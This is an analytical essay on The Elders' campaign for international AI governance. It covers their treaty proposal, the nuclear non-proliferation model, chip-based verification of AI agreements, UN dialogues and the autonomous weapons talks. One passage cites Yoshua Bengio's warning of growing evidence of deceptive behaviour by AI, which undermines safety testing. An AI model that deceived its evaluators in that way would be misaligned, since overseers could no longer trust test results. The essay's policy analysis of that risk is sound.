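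The case for AI as a danger comparable to climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons also rests far more on forecasts and expert judgement. Scientists can measure warming, Covid-19 killed millions, and nuclear arsenals exist. Expert judgement about AI has become more official since 2023. In June 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, an article from the UN information service UNRIC. The warning makes it more reasonable for former leaders to list AI alongside the other threats, but it doesn't show that the risk is as large as that of nuclear war.

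The argument for listing AI also involves some double counting, because nuclear weapons and pandemics were already on The Elders' list of existential threats. If AI only made those two threats worse, it would belong in the programmes that deal with them. The case for listing it separately depends on other dangers, such as misuse by governments, damage to democracy and AI that people can't control. The Elders said little about the last of these in 2023 or 2024.

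The Elders' grouping of ungoverned AI with three other existential threats is strongest as an argument for cooperation, because no country can protect itself from any of the four alone. It is less useful to a government deciding what to do next. Nuclear arms negotiators can start with warheads, which inspectors can count, but negotiators on AI would first have to agree on what to measure.

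## What The Elders ask of governments, and what governments have done

In 2023 The Elders asked for a treaty and a new agency and suggested how governments could get both, but no state appears to have tried. By September 2026 the group was instead asking the United States and China to open negotiations on common safety standards. Governments have held a series of talks on AI in the meantime, but they have not agreed on binding global rules.

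### The treaty proposal

The Elders wanted a country or group of countries to go to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote. The Assembly would ask the International Law Commission to draft a treaty creating an international AI safety agency. The Elders argued that no existing agency had both the mandate and the expertise for the job.

The commission consists of 34 lawyers whom the Assembly elects for five-year terms and who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. It usually appoints one member to study a subject, sends draft articles to governments for comment, revises them and returns them to the Assembly. Governments then decide whether to negotiate a treaty based on the draft. The commission can't force states to accept its draft, and it would need outside help with the technical parts of an AI treaty.

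The best precedent is the International Criminal Court. In 1989 Trinidad and Tobago asked the Assembly to revive the idea of the court, and the Assembly referred the question to the commission. The commission finished a draft in 1994, governments adopted a treaty in Rome in 1998, and it came into force in 2002. So a small state can start the process, but it took thirteen years, and the United States, China and Russia are still not members. If a state had requested an AI agency in 2023, the same timetable would have it start in 2036. Work on other subjects has gone more slowly. The commission took up crimes against humanity in 2014 and finished its draft articles in 2019, and governments plan to negotiate the treaty in 2028 and 2029.

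A successful request on AI would have required a public decision by the Assembly, so it would be hard to miss. A government may have raised the idea privately and dropped it, which would be much harder to trace.

### The nuclear model

The Elders took the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency as their models. Under the treaty, the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 kept them and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire them, and the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. The agency checks that the non-nuclear members keep their promise. Its inspectors compare nuclear material with each country's records, install cameras and seals, and take samples. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot punish anyone itself.

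For AI, the non-proliferation treaty would be a model for the rules and the bargain behind them, and the agency a model for inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union, rather than the commission, drafted that treaty. They submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva in 1967, and other governments then negotiated changes. The Elders wanted institutions like the nuclear ones, but they proposed a process closer to the one that created the criminal court.

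Inspection is the hardest part to copy. The nuclear agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, but dangerous AI has no comparable unit. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the think tank Chatham House argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that nuclear safeguards depend on materials with measurable physical properties, which AI lacks.

The best argument that states could verify an AI agreement is that inspectors could count chips. Companies train the most advanced models on many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that are hard to hide. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues examined how states could check each other's large-scale AI work without exposing its secrets. They identified six largely independent methods, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached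 to them and whistleblower programmes. They concluded that states could eventually verify compliance, but that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the tools.

Chips are still harder to regulate than plutonium. Researchers keep finding ways to build equally capable systems with less computing power, so negotiators would have to keep lowering any limit. A finished model is also a file that a thief can copy. Inspectors can learn from counting chips where someone could build a powerful system, but not whether the system is safe.

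Testing may not settle that either. In Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Yoshua Bengio pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI, which makes test results harder to trust. An agency would find it easier to check whether companies stayed within an agreed limit on computing than to certify systems as safe.

It is also unclear why the leading states would join. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty suited the superpowers partly because it stopped other countries from getting weapons the superpowers already had. An AI treaty would have to restrain the leading states themselves, since companies in the United States and China build most of the systems that worry The Elders. The later treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missiles are a closer precedent.

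Those treaties did not require the two sides to trust each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that an AI pact would not require trust either, and proposes one based on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. This is a good answer to the claim that rivals can't cooperate. But each side would still need enough confidence that the other was holding back, so the pact would depend on the verification tools that engineers have yet to finish.

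### How the demands changed

The Elders soon stopped pressing for the 2023 procedure. In their October 2024 statement, they backed an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, both of which governments had just endorsed in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology. They still wanted "meaningful and enforceable regulation", but they mentioned neither the commission nor a new agency. They also welcomed a report in which the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI considered an international agency but left the idea for later in case the risks grew. The Elders probably thought they could do more for plans already under way than for one that no government had taken up.

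| Text | Main request | Who should act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 statement | A treaty creating an AI safety agency | Any willing state, through the General Assembly |
| October 2024 statement | A UN scientific panel and global dialogue | The UN and its member states |
| Call to action, March 2026 | Regulation of companies and a more inclusive global dialogue | All governments |
| AI programme, 2026 | A global norm-setting body and a binding instrument on autonomous weapons | All governments |
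| AI Principles, September 2026 | Negotiations on common safety standards | The United States and China first |

The call to action, which five Elders and eleven others signed on 27 March 2026, has the widest scope and names three urgent areas. On peace and security, the signatories said that armed forces were putting commercial AI into weapons too early and that this was already enabling violations of international law. On rights, they pointed to mass surveillance, discrimination and political misinformation. On the environment, they said that data centres used more electricity than entire countries and were depleting water in places with drought.

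The signatories also wanted "AI safety" to include AI's social, political and economic effects. This wider definition would be awkward for a treaty, because inspectors who can judge whether a model helps someone build a pathogen are unlikely to know much about water use or biased hiring software. The signatories called the biological, chemical and nuclear risks potentially catastrophic but did not use the word "existential".

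The Elders' AI programme aims for a "global norm-setting body", which could be much weaker than the agency they called for in 2023. The nuclear agency sends inspectors as well as publishing safety standards, but a body that only set norms could not find out who was breaking them. The Elders have not said which kind of body they want. They are more specific about weapons, and want international law to govern all military use of AI, including commercial systems. They also want a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision.

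In the AI Principles, published on 21 September 2026, The Elders accused governments of failing to protect their peoples and asked the United States and China to "take the lead" in starting negotiations. The principles themselves are mostly about how leaders should behave at home:

- Leaders should tell people what AI can and cannot do, and what even its makers do not know.
- They should enforce existing law, write the law that is missing and break up excessive concentrations of power.
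- They should not depend on the AI industry for advice, infrastructure or campaign support while trying to govern it.
- They should reject weapons that select their own targets, and commercial AI that shapes who becomes a target.
- They should give everyone whom AI affects a chance to take part in decisions about it.

Since 2023 The Elders have kept their view that companies can't regulate themselves and that no country can manage the risks alone. They have added concerns about military use, the environment and the political power of AI companies. The larger change is whom they ask to act first. Any UN member could have started the 2023 procedure, but the 2026 request depends on the governments of the two leading countries, and either can stop the plan by doing nothing. The new approach is closer to how the nuclear treaty came about, and it makes sense because rules without those two countries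 would miss most of the danger.

The Elders now cite the ban on chemical weapons and the repair of the ozone layer, as well as nuclear controls, as precedents. The ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, may be the most useful. It restricted trade with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join.

Individual members have asked for more than the group has. In July 2026 Santos and Mukwege signed the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a declaration adopted at the Vatican. Its signatories called for a treaty against the reckless use of AI in nuclear command systems and for mechanisms to enable a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development". They also said no organisation should start fully automated self-improvement of AI without the means to monitor and halt it. If a slowdown is a measure governments should be able to order in an emergency,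 the declaration is compatible with the group's later line about not slowing progress, but The Elders have not put it that way.

### What governments agreed

In October 2024, The Elders backed a global dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the panel presented a preliminary report there. Finlay and the Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora wrote in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that 170 countries attended. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of them had never taken part in any discussion on AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Their attendance is progress on The Elders' demand for wider participation.

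The dialogue did much less to advance their demand for rules. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora pointed out that the scientists and diplomats were still working separately. They wanted a formal link between the two before the next dialogue in May 2027, and independent tests of new systems before release. In a speech at the Vatican that month, *AI must be developed and governed in the interests of humanity*, Santos said there was "currently no binding global governance mechanism for AI". The Council of Europe did open a narrower binding convention, on AI and human rights, for signature in 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. But it excludes national defence and creates no inspectorate.

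Statements at the UN meetings in September went further. On the day The Elders published their principles, leaders of 22 countries and institutions called for human oversight of AI and common rules among UN members. El Pregonero's *Líderes de veintidós países e instituciones piden que la IA sea supervisada* (2026) lists Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore among the signatories, but not the United States or China. Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) reports that the next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

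Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the United States and China had just held their first AI dialogue, although their officials had also met on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Xi Jinping was in Washington that week. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, judged that both governments and the AI industry had chosen "ceremony over action". The Elders' main request of 2026 has produced no known negotiation on common standards, though the two governments have a channel in which one could begin.

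On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown hosted by the UN and Barbados, Guterres asked member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. allAfrica reported that he wanted the framework to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. This is the closest the UN has come to what The Elders wanted their agency to do. But Guterres did not ask for a treaty, and he leaves office at the end of December.

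Two leaders at Bridgetown suggested ways to act without waiting for Washington or Beijing. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted buyers to be able to cut off a company's models in an emergency. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept security principles before selling in a country's market. His proposal resembles the trade rules in the ozone treaty and would give the leading developers some reason to comply. It would work much better for a large bloc of buyers than for Barbados alone, and any bloc that shut out those developers would lose access to some of the best systems.

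### Autonomous weapons

The Elders have been most directly involved in the talks on autonomous weapons. On 23 September 2026 they co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and the Future of Life Institute, and Santos spoke there. Ministers called on states to start negotiating a binding treaty in November. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that more than 70 states had declared earlier that month that they were willing to begin.

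The Elders did not get the treaty talks they asked for. The November meeting in Geneva took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty.

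Max Tegmark called the result an "empty agreement" and urged governments to take the issue to another forum in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), published by The Elders' campaign partner, the Future of Life Institute. Governments frustrated with the same convention succeeded in negotiating a ban on landmines outside it in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Tegmark's criticism is fair about timing, since armies can deploy many weapons in two years. But the agreement gives governments a deadline for a text, and the countries with the most advanced weapons are still part of the talks.

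The outcome is a poor sign for a general AI treaty. Autonomous weapons are a much narrower subject, and most governments already want binding rules on them. If governments can't agree on a treaty there by consensus, they are unlikely to agree on one for advanced AI that way. A majority in the General Assembly could still start the 2023 procedure over the objections of the leading states, but it could not make those states join.

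### Evidence of influence

Governments have moved towards several of The Elders' positions, but there is little evidence that The Elders influenced them. The idea of an AI agency modelled on the nuclear one was already circulating when The Elders adopted it. OpenAI's leaders proposed something similar on 22 May 2023, about a week before the Seoul statement. Guterres said in June that he favoured the idea, but he could have got it from several places.

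The scientific panel and the dialogue probably have other origins too. Governments had adopted the Global Digital Compact a month before The Elders endorsed it. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) credit the advisory body's report with helping to bring about both institutions. They add that a submission from their own organisation informed the report's recommendations; many groups were lobbying for similar things.

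Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chair the UN panel, signed The Elders' call to action. So did Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, and Kenya later joined the September declaration. These links gave The Elders a way to be heard, but The Elders could just as easily have taken ideas from the experts.

The case that The Elders influenced governments is somewhat stronger on weapons, because they helped stage a forum where ministers made a specific demand. Four of the six governments that co-sponsored the forum (Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Mexico) were among the seven that proposed treaty negotiations in November. But Guterres had already set 2026 as the deadline for starting such negotiations, and governments willing to sponsor the forum probably supported a treaty before The Elders became involved. No minister or negotiator is known to have credited the group with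 changing a government's position on AI.
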